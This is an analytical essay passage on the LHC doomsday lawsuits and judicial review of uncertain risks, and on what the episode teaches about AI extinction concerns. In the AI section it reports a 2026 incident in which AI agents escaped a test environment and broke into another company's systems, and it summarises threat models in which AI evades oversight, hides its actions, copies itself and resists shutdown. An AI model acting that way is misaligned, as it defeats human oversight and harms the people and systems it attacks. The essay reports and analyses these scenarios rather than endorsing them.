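Wagner appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Three judges heard the case in Honolulu on 17 June 2010, when the LHC was already running. On 24 August, in *Luis Sancho v. Us Department of Energy* (2010), they upheld the dismissal because Wagner lacked standing, a ground Gillmor had not considered. To have standing in a US federal court, a plaintiff must show that there is a real or credibly threatened injury, that the defendant's conduct caused it, and that a win would probably put it right.

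Wagner failed on every count. The judges found no "credible threat of harm", only an allegation of "potential adverse consequences", and they held that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. Even if Wagner had shown an injury, CERN had built the LHC and ran it, so the destruction of the Earth would be "in no way attributable" to a missing American environmental statement. An order against the US government would also not have affected CERN's operation of the LHC. CERN itself was not a party, because nobody had properly served it with the court papers. The Swiss embassy had told the Hawaii court in August 2008 that CERN disputed the court's jurisdiction on those grounds.

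The judges decided that Wagner had not supported his claim of a "credible threat," which is different from deciding that the claim was false. Their opinion is only a few paragraphs long and discusses none of the safety reports. They also issued it as an unpublished memorandum, which generally does not bind later courts.

### CERN's immunity and the European cases

The obvious alternative was to sue CERN in Switzerland or France, but its treaties with those countries make that almost impossible, because they give it immunity from legal process and protect its grounds and archives from interference. Intergovernmental organisations usually have such protection, which prevents a host country from controlling them through its courts. In June 2008 Schröter sued CERN in a Zurich district court, claiming a danger to the plaintiff's own life. According to Johnson, the court dismissed the case because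 of CERN's immunity.

The treaties require CERN to provide another way to settle private disputes, such as arbitration. In 2009 Johnson could find nobody who had asked for it, and he doubted that it would help, since CERN would decide its form. He also noted that CERN has no immunity in the United States. CERN planned to have computers at Fermilab, in Illinois, handle about an eighth of the collider's data, and he thought this gave courts there enough of a connection to hear a case against CERN. Wagner and Sancho had sued in Hawaii, thousands of kilometres from Fermilab.

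Opponents also tried to influence CERN through its member states, each of which has a vote on its council. In Germany, a plaintiff sued to make the government use its membership to prevent the collider from running at full power, in a case Johnson also lists as Schröter. The administrative court in Cologne ruled against the plaintiff on 8 September 2008, two days before the first beam, and the state's higher administrative court did the same later that year.

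The plaintiff then went to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht. In BVerfG (2010), dated 18 February, the judges declined to take up the complaint because the plaintiff had not substantiated it. A news report, *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), quotes them as saying the woman was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". They added that the "overwhelming scientific opinion" saw no danger in the experiments. The ruling was formally about admissibility, but the judges did consider whether the scientific claim made sense and how many scientists agreed with it.

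Rössler's group applied to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg for an emergency order to halt the collider's planned start. The court hears complaints against states, and Johnson lists this one under the name Goritschnig, against Austria, another CERN member. The court refused in a brief email dated 29 August 2008 and gave no reasons.

A later decision in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia came closest to a ruling on the physics. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quotes the state's justice ministry as saying that, given CERN's 2003 and 2008 safety reports, a hazard was "impossible" according to the state of science. The quotation is a machine translation, so the original may have been less absolute. It may have been reasonable for the court to rely on those reports, since no equally thorough study pointed the other way, but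 doing so meant trusting the organisation whose machine was in dispute.

### What a judge could do without understanding the physics

Johnson asked what a court should do if it could not dismiss such a case on procedural grounds. American judges can stop an activity merely because it is dangerous, although they rarely do. His best example is a 1946 case in which a railway company feared that a Kentucky coal mine would cause a hillside to slide onto its trains. About equal numbers of experts testified on each side, and the trial judge let the mining continue. The appeals court reversed the decision, writing that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

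A plaintiff who wants to stop something quickly can ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the end of the trial. Under one version of the rule, the plaintiff has to raise "serious questions" and show that refusing the order would do much more harm than granting it. If the alleged harm is the end of the world, the harm requirement is easy to meet, so the decision depends on whether the questions are serious.

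Johnson didn't think a judge could answer that by studying the physics. The hearing may come only ten days after the defendant gets notice, and he had spent far longer on the dispute without feeling able to say which scientists were right. He also thought expert witnesses would not settle it, because nearly all of them feared either for their livelihoods or for their lives. Under the Supreme Court's usual standard for expert evidence, judges consider, among other things, whether anyone can test the theory, and testing this one would mean running the collider.

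Johnson concluded that a judge should examine the people and institutions behind the assurances. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he developed the idea further, advising courts to consider the scientists' organisational culture, the norms of their community, who holds power in it, and how complicated the safety argument is. Bias would not make someone believe that 2 + 2 = 5, but in a long chain of reasoning scientists have to choose their assumptions and data, and bias can affect each choice.

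A judge can also compare what scientists say about their own experiments with what they say about risks in other fields. Johnson's example is Lisa Randall, a particle physicist who called the danger from the LHC "essentially nonexistent". In the same book she criticised financial experts for ignoring unlikely disasters and for having conflicts of interest. She admitted that she did not quite know how to reconcile this criticism with her reliance on experts about the collider.

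Johnson found plenty of reasons at CERN for a judge to be sceptical. All five members of the LSAG belonged to CERN's theory division. Giddings was not on CERN's staff, but he expected to take up a visiting position there when he worked on the black-hole paper. Jos Engelen, CERN's chief scientific officer, said that officials had been told to describe the probability of a disaster as zero rather than very small. In 2010 Ellis called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion" because, he said, the cosmic-ray argument always answered the latest speculation. Johnson did not claim that any of this made the LHC dangerous.

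Judging the people can mislead a court because biased people can be right. Most of the warning signs on Johnson's list were present at CERN, and nobody has since shown that its main conclusion was wrong. A judge who acted on those signs could have stopped a harmless machine for years. Johnson also misread one of them. He wrote that CERN "stopped relying on Hawking radiation" after a well-known physicist questioned the theory in 2004, but the LSAG still argued in 2008 that black holes should decay. A judge under time pressure could easily make the same mistake, since Johnson made it after years of work on the subject.

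A better question would have been how complicated the argument was. A judge could follow the cosmic-ray comparison for vacuum decay, which takes a few lines of arithmetic. The case against a stable, neutral black hole needed a long paper, and in 2003 nobody had written it. Johnson's approach would have pointed a court to the weakest part of the safety case at the time, but would not have shown whether that weakness mattered.

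Johnson's approach could also allow one plaintiff to stop almost any experiment. Someone who describes a way for an experiment to end the world will always win the comparison of harms, and because the leading experts on a new kind of experiment usually have a stake in it, the plaintiff can always allege bias. Courts would therefore need a minimum standard for the claim itself. Johnson cites an 1892 case in which a New York court refused to stop blasting beside a damaged property, partly because a ban would have ended all public improvements in the city. The court invited the plaintiff to come back with better evidence. The German Constitutional Court's demand for a coherent account works in much the same way. But a judge who applies it has to make at least a basic judgement about the science, which Johnson hoped to avoid.

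Johnson still thought courts should hear these cases. He argued that courts weigh evidence impartially and, because they are open to complaints, can give people some control over risks that others impose on them. Gillmor had left such disputes to politics, but whether voters should have had a say is a separate question from whether judges can decide these cases.

### The first AI extinction lawsuits

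Opponents of advanced AI have also gone to court. On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California state court in San Francisco. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI* reports that their complaint cites warnings from people at the companies about "the deaths of literally every human being on the planet". According to Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026), the groups want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its current best model. As of mid-November, the court had not ruled.

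Several of the problems that defeated Wagner are smaller in this case. The defendants build and control the AI systems, and they have no treaty immunity. The plaintiffs also cite a California law that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. A court order could make these five companies stop, but it would not directly bind developers in other countries, so the companies could argue that it would reduce the danger only a little.

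The plaintiffs also have a kind of evidence that Wagner lacked. Nobody at CERN had warned that the LHC might destroy the Earth, but senior figures at several of these companies have said that AI might kill everyone. The complaint also describes harm that has already happened, including a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. A judge could therefore rule on the break-ins without deciding whether AI might cause human extinction. That would make the case easier to hear, but the resulting order might be much narrower than the freeze the groups want.

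Suits over AI extinction face a harder test in federal court, as a recent climate case shows. ELR's *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026) summarises a Ninth Circuit ruling of 2 June against 22 young people who had challenged three presidential orders on energy. The judges held that the plaintiffs could only speculate that the orders had caused the government actions they feared, and that granting the request would require "extensive judicial supervision" of energy policy. Neither reason depended on how many people share the harm, but widely shared harms often run into both problems because they tend to have many causes and no single order would end them. A suit blaming the US government for failing to regulate AI would probably fail in the same way, since the government, as in Wagner's case, would not be building the dangerous technology itself.

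The federal standing rule does not bind state courts, so the groups avoid it by suing in state court in San Francisco. But since 2004, California has required private plaintiffs suing under its unfair competition law to show that they lost money or property because of the conduct they complain about. The extinction they fear has not yet caused any such loss, so the groups will probably need to rely on costs they have already paid.

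State governments don't have to show this kind of personal loss when they enforce their own consumer laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and in September it asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. In October eight states sued OpenAI as well, mainly over harm to ChatGPT users. They also want a court to bar the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

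Judges may still decide that the matter belongs to politicians, as Gillmor did. A Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state. According to his article in Today Headline, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the company argued that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. He answered that he was not comfortable leaving such decisions to a president and a Congress that had done nothing to regulate AI. He had spent two years working with state legislators on AI rules before he sued, but those efforts had failed early on.

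If a judge did reach the question of extinction, Johnson's approach would work differently from how it did at CERN. People with a stake in the collider gave the safety assurances, and he advised courts to be wary of them. With AI, some of the warnings come from people with a stake in the technology, and a judge might trust those more because they seem to go against the speakers' interests, although companies can gain from making their products sound powerful. Johnson's suggestion of comparing what people say in different settings would help here. Athrappully reports that the complaint cites a securities filing, made two days before the suit, in which Anthropic said the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Investors can sue over false statements in such filings, so a judge could reasonably take that warning more seriously than one in an interview.

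## Three views of what the episode teaches about AI

People draw three different lessons about AI from the collider case. On the expert-review view, it shows that qualified experts should examine such claims and answer them publicly, and that the work should proceed without a vote. On the flawed-process view, the LHC was probably safe, but insiders with a stake in the project made the decision and left the public out. On the different-case view, physicists could refute the collider fears, but nobody has so far refuted the AI extinction concern, so the collider case is no guide to dismissing it. A person could hold parts of all three, for instance by thinking that CERN's physicists were right, that CERN should have consulted outsiders, and that neither point helps much in judging claims about AI.

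### The expert-review view

The parts of this argument come from physicists who were writing about colliders and did not mention AI. No prominent author seems to have put the parts together and applied them to AI, and people who merely doubt that AI will kill everyone need not accept the result. Together, the parts make this chain:

1. Anyone can describe a way for a new technology to end the world, and experts need far longer to answer the claim than its author needed to make it.
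2. When people made such claims about the collider, the physicists best able to judge them did so and published their reasoning.
3. The physicists were right.
4. If frightened members of the public could have stopped the machine, nobody would have found the Higgs boson there in 2012.
5. The AI extinction concern is another claim of this kind, so AI experts should examine it and answer it while the work continues.

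The first premise is well supported. Accelerators had attracted such fears before. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) compares strangelets and microscopic black holes with an older candidate for supposedly consuming the Earth, a dense form of nuclear matter proposed by the theorists T. D. Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick. Michael Peskin, a particle theorist, wrote in APS Physics that it is "morbid fun to speculate about such things". Answering the speculation takes longer. Physics World reported that Ellis told a conference in San Diego that his colleagues had taken "months" out of their research to calculate what the tiny black holes would do.

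The physicist Tony Rothman criticized the collider scare in two versions of an essay, Project Syndicate's *Apocalypse Not Now* and Scientific American's *Apocalypsis du Jour, Amnesia Forever!* He grouped the scare with Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000, and the supposed Mayan prophecy of the world's end in 2012. When such a prophecy fails, he wrote, the prophets go quiet until the next one. He complained that scientists had lost "man-years" refuting the black-hole claims, that the lawsuits had cost millions of dollars, and that the panic had drawn attention away from more serious matters, such as the safety of nuclear power stations and biological research. He wanted prophets to put an expiry date on their predictions and promise to keep quiet once it had passed.

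Rothman accidentally contributed to the scare. In 2008 he wrote that if a Russian physicist's calculation was correct, black holes made at CERN "might actually survive long enough to be taken seriously". He meant that physicists would take them seriously as a phenomenon, but readers thought he meant as a threat to the Earth. The online argument that followed was about his credentials and the Russian's, and hardly anyone discussed the calculation.

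Parts of his complaint are weaker than they sound. In Scientific American he said that the lawsuits "doubtlessly" involved millions, which is a guess, and in Project Syndicate he stated it as fact. Y2K is also a poor example, because programmers spent years correcting the date fault before 2000, and the warnings may be why little went wrong.

The second premise has some good evidence from Brookhaven. *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, by the theoretical physicist Francesco Calogero (2001), reports that the laboratory's panel wrote in October 1999 that cosmic rays hitting the Moon gave "ample reassurance" about strangelets. The physicists Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz then pointed out that a strangelet made on the Moon, unlike one made at RHIC, would be moving fast and might break up before it did any harm.

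They argued instead that if cosmic rays made dangerous strangelets in space, stars would sweep them up and explode, and astronomers see only about five such explosions per thousand years. This gave an upper limit on the risk of one in 500 million for each year that RHIC ran. But this limit had a gap too, because a strangelet might last long enough to cause a disaster in a laboratory and still decay before it reached a star. In May 2000 the Brookhaven panel published a revised report that dropped the "ample reassurance" sentence and relied mainly on theory. In a reference, the panel thanked Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, and Walter Wagner for correspondence about strangelets that decay.

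Supporters of expert review can point out that open criticism corrected an overstatement within seven months. Opponents can reply that the amateur whom physicists later mocked for suing helped find the problem.

As for the third premise, the physicists were right about the LHC, but it is harder to say what that proves about other warnings. Anyone looking back at a warning of human extinction will find either that it was false or that somebody prevented the disaster, because nobody would have survived if it had come true. People would therefore see a long list of failed doomsday prophecies whether or not some of the warnings were justified. Experts who reassure people have also made mistakes. Calogero gives the example of Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, who dismissed the prospect of using nuclear energy as "moonshine".

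One version of the fourth premise is hard to deny. Writing about exploring the unknown, Martin Rees said that "there is a hidden cost of saying no" (quoted in Overbye, 2008, *Gauging a Collider's Odds of Creating a Black Hole*, *New York Times*). De Rújula warned in the same article that applying insurers' arithmetic to every imaginable catastrophe would lead to "World Paralysis". But giving the public a say is different from giving a veto to whoever is most frightened. Only a small minority in the New Zealand poll were worried, so a majority vote there would probably have let the collider run. An outside review would have taken time, but so did the repairs after the helium accident, and physicists still found the Higgs boson.

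Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise. The first four describe one scare about one machine, and they apply to AI only if the AI extinction concern is the same kind of claim. Rothman also departed from CERN's approach by suggesting an international body that would appoint disinterested panels to hear such disputes, and he told scientists to stop being dismissive of public worries. On those points he is close to those who think CERN decided badly.

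### The flawed-process view

Mark Slouka, a Czech-American novelist, has made this argument about both technologies. In May 2008 he published an opinion piece about the LHC in the *Los Angeles Times*, which he had titled "The Extinction Lottery". He accepted that science could never be a democracy, but argued that the need for debate should grow with the risk, and that people should have some say when life on Earth was at stake. He returned to the subject in 2026 in *Nobody's Asking Us*, which begins with a neighbour in Moravia who had to ask his permission to build a tool shed against his fence. Nobody had asked the public about the collider, he writes, and nobody is asking about AI, although he thinks the odds of disaster with AI are "vastly higher".

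People are entitled to a say in risks that others impose on them, especially when they could lose everything, and a machine that might kill everyone imposes such a risk on everyone. At CERN, people who wanted the collider to run also judged whether it was safe, and the public had no direct way to overrule them. The collider turned out to be harmless, but this doesn't show that CERN decided properly, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has still made a bad decision. AI companies now judge the safety of their own products in a similar way, and some of the technology's inventors say that it could be catastrophic. If the process was wrong for the collider, it is worse for AI. Johnson and Calogero made the point about reviewers with a stake in the outcome, and Slouka made the moral argument.

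Slouka's account of the physics is unreliable. He writes that "Nobel laureates in nuclear physics" had "crunched the numbers" and found a non-zero chance that the collider would instantly end all life on Earth. He adds that one scientist, using insurers' methods, estimated the odds to be about the same as winning a long-shot lottery.

He probably took this from Overbye's article, which appeared a few weeks before his own and called Calogero a "co-winner" of the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. That prize went to the physicist Joseph Rotblat and to the Pugwash Conferences, a movement of scientists concerned with disarmament. Calogero accepted Pugwash's share as its secretary general, but he was not a laureate himself, and the prize was not for physics.

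Calogero had not calculated a chance of disaster either. He said that the chance of ending the world was not zero, but he said the same of taking a breath. His paper, which first appeared in 2000, explains and criticises other people's work on strangelets at RHIC and at ALICE, the LHC's heavy-ion experiment. He wanted more effort on "quantitative estimates" than he had seen. He thought that simple calculations ruled out black holes, and he called his own view "not one of serious concern" because the experts unanimously saw no danger.

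The lottery comparison and the insurance method also come from different sources. Overbye reported an upper limit of one in 50 million on the chance of a strangelet disaster at RHIC, and compared it with the odds of winning some lottery jackpots. Kent used insurers' arithmetic to turn that limit into expected deaths, dividing six billion people by 50 million to get up to 120 over ten years of running. Slouka combined the two and applied the result to a different machine. He also treated an upper limit as an estimate, a mistake that Calogero had warned against. A limit that is too high to be reassuring shows only that one argument for safety is too weak, and the real risk may be far smaller.

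Two Nobel laureates in physics did write about these fears, but both played them down. Wilczek did so in the reply to Wagner that Steve Mirsky recalls in *Scientific American*, and Sheldon Glashow wrote with Richard Wilson in *Nature* that the risks "were always minimal". In a comment under his 2026 essay, Slouka also credited Calogero with a warning that the growth of collider black holes "deserves careful attention", but Plaga wrote that passage, eight years after Calogero's paper.

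These mistakes weaken Slouka's argument because he says the need for debate depends on the risk, and by that principle the public has little claim to a debate if the risk was close to nothing. But when he wrote in May 2008, people outside physics had much less information than they have now, and CERN had not yet given them enough for the debate he wanted. Overbye had reported in April that CERN's latest safety study, from 2003, spent three pages on black holes and gave no odds, and that an anonymous committee was still preparing a fuller report. The long calculation by Giddings and Mangano came out in June.

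Calogero's main complaint was about candour, because most of the colleagues he spoke to seemed to care more about public relations than about complete objectivity. Some dismissed the matter with jokes, although they wanted outside oversight of biologists who modify genes. He said that reviewers should have no stake in an experiment and should finish before a laboratory had spent so much that cancelling would be very hard. He also proposed using two teams. A blue team would assess the danger as objectively as possible, and a red team would try, with sound science, to prove that the experiment was dangerous. Two teams would have been useful at CERN, where people "never had any doubts" that the LHC was safe, according to Cartlidge (2010), in *Law and the end of the world*. A red team might have noticed in 2003 that nobody had worked through the case of a stable, neutral black hole.

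People who criticise the process disagree about the remedy. Calogero asked whether it was fair that non-Americans had no say over RHIC, but he wanted scientists to have the main influence on such decisions. He told Overbye that "a crusade" against the LHC would be dangerous. The Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe* points out that there was no notice-and-comment period, in which a US agency publishes a proposal and considers public responses before acting.

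Arvidsson's (2023) doctoral thesis in law, *Safeguarding the Far Future*, uses the LHC as a model for dealing with other threats to human survival, among which he lists artificial general intelligence. Like Johnson, he proposes that reviewers examine the people and organisations behind a risk assessment instead of choosing between scientific theories, but he does not limit the task to courts. He says his proposal would have the same value even if the collider had never posed any risk. For AI, it would presumably mean that outsiders audit the companies' own safety claims.

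Slouka doesn't say how to ask the public. He writes that no mechanism exists because nobody has thought that asking might be useful or right. This overlooks the October 2025 call to ban superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it.

### The different-case view

Derek Leben, an American philosopher, thinks that the two fears may not belong in the same category. Leben, in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), asks how likely an activity must be to destroy humanity before the danger outweighs every benefit. He borrows his answer from Blaise Pascal, who argued that any chance of an infinite reward or punishment from God outweighs all finite considerations. Taken literally, this would let the most far-fetched doomsday claim stop anything, so Leben adds a threshold: a risk counts only if it is plausible. Rössler's black hole, he says, "may not qualify as a plausible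 existential risk, while AI could". His argument against building AI then has three premises:

1. A plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit.
2. The destruction of humanity by AI would be an infinite loss.
3. There is a plausible chance that AI will destroy humanity.

Leben gives two reasons for putting AI on the other side of the threshold. The first is that scientists largely dismissed Rössler, while several research groups have spent millions of dollars studying the dangers of AI. This is weak evidence, since people who were already worried founded some of those groups. The second is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a very powerful AI could have any of a huge range of aims, so its aims would very probably conflict with human ones, and killing everyone might be the easiest way for it to end the conflict. Bostrom's argument is at least about AI itself,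 but Leben doesn't say where the threshold lies or how to measure a claim against it.

The view is stronger when it rests on evidence physicists could check, which for black holes was the survival of old white dwarfs. In Discover's *Talking About LHC Safety*, the physicist Sean Carroll denied that this argument relied on any "arrogant presumption that we understand physics at high energies". He said that no scenario allowed such black holes to form without leaving other signs that astronomers could see. The collider fears therefore failed because of evidence about stars, which has no bearing on superintelligence, and nobody has yet found an equally strong substitute. The Earth's survival after 2008 is not a good reason to doubt the AI extinction concern, though there may be others.

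Rothman would probably object that a claim does not become plausible just because nobody can refute it, and that untestable claims are the easiest to make. The objection is fair, so people who fear AI need positive reasons for their fear. The difference between the LHC and AI removes one argument against their view but does not provide one for it.

Leben favours building AI. He says humanity might also die out because it lacked a superintelligent AI to protect it from some other threat. He illustrates this with Isaac Asimov's story "The Last Question", in which people have colonised the universe with the help of AI but still face the universe's slow death. He calls extinction by AI Catastrophe α and extinction for lack of AI Catastrophe β. If both are plausible, he argues, the two infinite losses cancel out and only the ordinary benefits remain, which favour building AI because it might end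 poverty and disease. He admits that his confidence in β is "only a personal credence".

The infinite losses do not cancel in the way he says. If both choices carry an infinite expected loss, the calculation cannot rank them at all, and adding finite benefits makes no difference. Suppose instead that extinction is a very large but finite loss L, that B is the ordinary benefit of building AI, and that p(α) and p(β) are the chances of extinction with AI and without it. Building AI is then the better choice only if

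(p(α) − p(β)) × L < B

Because L is so much larger than B, the answer depends almost entirely on which chance is larger. The two risks offset each other only if they are nearly equal, and Leben gives no reason to think they are.

Leben also compares building AI with never building it, although people could build it later. Calogero put the chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide will hit the Earth at about one in 100 million per year, so a century's delay would add an asteroid risk of about one in a million. Engineered diseases or nuclear war could add much more risk. Leben is still right that refusing to build AI has its own dangers, as Rees said of refusing to explore. A person can therefore think that the collider is no guide to AI and still want companies to build it.

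### Where the views part

The deepest disagreement is about evidence. The different-case view depends on AI having no equivalent of the cosmic-ray and white-dwarf evidence for the collider's safety. If similar evidence were found for AI, the expert-review view would become much stronger.

Without it, people have to rely more on expert judgement, so it matters how many experts share each fear. Calogero could call the physicists unanimous, but surveys show that AI researchers are divided.

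The views also differ on how small a chance of catastrophe is tolerable. Supporters of expert review tend to treat a remote enough danger as no danger, which Kent criticized in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Leben does not give a number for his threshold of plausibility.

The last question is who should decide. Slouka wants the public to have a say, Calogero wanted candid scientists to have the most influence, and Rothman suggested disinterested panels. CERN's management chose the physicists who reviewed the collider's safety, then went ahead with the project.

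## Whether AI has an equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent described two ways to refute a claim that an experiment will end the world. One is to show that the feared process contradicts well-established physics, and the other is to show that it would already have had effects that people should have seen but have not. Physicists used both against the collider fears. The critics had described a definite process, theorists understood ordinary matter well enough to calculate what the process would do, and cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions for billions of years. With AI, the feared process is described more vaguely, there is barely any theory to predict what it would do, and nobody has found an equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence.

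### How AI might do it, and what theory can say

Giddings and Mangano could use a trapped black hole's mass, speed and rate of growth to calculate how long it would take to consume the Earth. People who fear AI mostly describe their catastrophe in words. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives the usual versions. In one, a system evades oversight, copies itself and resists shutdown, then attacks infrastructure or develops biological weapons. In another, an AI builds better versions of itself faster than people can follow. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) more systematically maps the causal chains that could lead to several kinds of catastrophe, to find measures that would interrupt them. But it counts several million deaths as a catastrophe, so a complete chain could still fall far short of extinction. Nobody can calculate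 how capable an AI would have to be to complete each step in these chains.

Unlike a black hole, a superintelligence could also change its plans if people blocked them, since by definition it plans better than people do. Many who worry about AI therefore see no need to specify how it would cause extinction, just as a beginner can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat them. A sceptic can answer that beginners have seen grandmasters win, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence act.

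This makes the AI extinction concern harder to refute than the black-hole claim, but people can still test parts of it. According to Axios, AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown before it could end the world. Researchers can look for each of these abilities in existing systems. If models kept improving in other ways without acquiring them, the concern would become less plausible.

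Physicists can calculate how a proton will pass through rock, but engineers can't calculate what a trained AI model will do in a new situation, even though they can read every number inside it. AI researchers have no agreed way to calculate the risk of extinction, according to *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, from the research group AI Impacts. It says this is because the theory of intelligence lacks the strong foundation of nuclear physics, and because no human has ever dealt with an intelligence more capable than all humans.

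Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, doesn't think the lack of objective probabilities sets AI apart. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, so Price considers the difference one of degree. He also puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss the AI extinction concern, since wrongly dismissing it would do far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously.

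The difference of degree is large, because the *Challenger* engineers had designed the part they were worried about and had data on it, while nobody has designed a superintelligence. Price's burden-of-proof rule also determines only who has to produce the evidence. It would have been fair to apply it to CERN in 2003, and CERN's physicists had met that burden by 2008. AI developers can't yet meet it, but that may be because they lack the theory, and the danger might still be small.

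### The calculation about the atmosphere

Physicists can sometimes assess a danger without a natural comparison. During the Second World War, some scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. As with the black hole, nobody could safely test this, but physicists knew enough about nuclear reactions to calculate the risk. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and its nuclei can fuse and release energy, but the reaction can spread only if it heats the air faster than the air loses energy, mostly as radiation. The scientists found that the losses would be larger.

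Manhattan Project scientists described the risk of igniting the atmosphere in different ways. Arthur Compton, who led one of the project's laboratories, reportedly spoke of a tiny remaining chance. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division, said in 1976 that ignition was "simply impossible". Their disagreement was small because both were describing the same calculation, which had shown that the danger was very small. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for AI, which is why expert estimates of the risk from AI vary so widely.

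A calculation can also be wrong in ways its authors don't suspect. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, expected between 4 and 8 megatons and got 15. They had left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the test as an example of experts with a sound theory and the wrong model. Their paper came out a few weeks after the first beam at the LHC, and it separates the chance of a disaster from the chance that a safety argument is mistaken:

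P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that its safety argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does, the real risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Ord and his colleagues applied this reasoning to the calculation by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz about strangelets at RHIC, which had about 30 steps. With one chance in 10,000 of an error at each step, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, which is far more than the risk it was meant to limit.

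"Probing the Improbable" recommends using several independent arguments, so that one still holds if another fails. It credits Giddings and Mangano with doing this well, since they relied separately on black hole decay, electric charge and the survival of old stars, but it says the safety report should not be the final word. The paper's formula adjusts a risk estimate for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed, which matters most when there is a good argument that the risk is tiny. Nobody has such an argument about superintelligence, so the formula has no estimate to correct.

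### Candidates for a natural comparison

The cosmic-ray argument was strong because natural collisions were numerous, many had far more energy than the LHC's, and most of the feared products would have done the same damage whether they were made in nature or at the LHC. Possible AI equivalents include other technologies, other species, human organisations and the AI systems already in use, but each lacks at least one of these strengths.

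People have feared many past technologies and are still here, which may seem reassuring. One example is the recombinant DNA scare of the 1970s. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues persuaded him to stop, and in 1974 a committee he chaired asked for a moratorium on some kinds of experiment, which biologists respected. In 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California let most of the research go ahead under strict guidelines. The experiments proved mostly safe, and officials gradually relaxed many of the rules. AI Impacts quotes Berg as saying in 2007 that the scientists had overestimated the risks but "had no data as a basis for deciding".

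Biologists got that data by running contained experiments, so they could test their fear as they went. Other fears can't be tested this way. Astronomers have argued since about 2005 over whether to send signals to possible alien civilisations, which might be hostile, and no experiment short of sending them would settle the question. AI falls between these cases because researchers can study today's systems but not yet the ones people fear most.

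The reassuring record of surviving dangerous technologies also has a statistical flaw that physicists had to deal with. In 2005, five years after RHIC started up, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival was poor evidence that planets rarely get destroyed, because even if disasters were common, any observers would be on a planet that had survived. They corrected for this by looking at when the Earth formed. If planets were usually destroyed early, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. From this they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. The correction worked because astronomers can estimate when other planets formed. Nobody can make the same correction for dangerous technologies, because nobody knows of any other civilisation that has developed them.

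Evolution is a more direct comparison because it has produced intelligence. Humans have wiped out many other species, which is an alarming precedent if AI is to humans as humans are to those species. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay that Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues wrote soon after a 2023 public statement on extinction risk, disputes this reading. It concludes that intelligence is not the deciding factor in extinctions, because less intelligent species have caused them too. When plants spread and diversified in the Late Devonian, they changed the atmosphere, which may have helped kill three quarters of all species.

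The Devonian example shows that a species can cause extinctions without intelligence, but not that great intelligence is safe. It may even support the worry a little, because the plants did their damage as a side effect, which is how many people expect a misaligned AI to do it. The bigger problem with using evolution as the equivalent of cosmic rays is that cosmic rays exceed the LHC's energy, whereas evolution has, as far as anyone knows, never produced anything more intelligent than a human. The one time it produced human-level intelligence, the less intelligent species did badly.

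Companies and states are a better comparison in this respect, because they can do things that no single person can. They hold knowledge that none of their members has, and sometimes pursue ends that few of their members want. People have kept most of them in check with laws, elections, strikes and competition, although states have also killed millions of people. If AI systems resembled companies closely enough, this record would be the best available evidence that humans can live alongside agents more capable than themselves.

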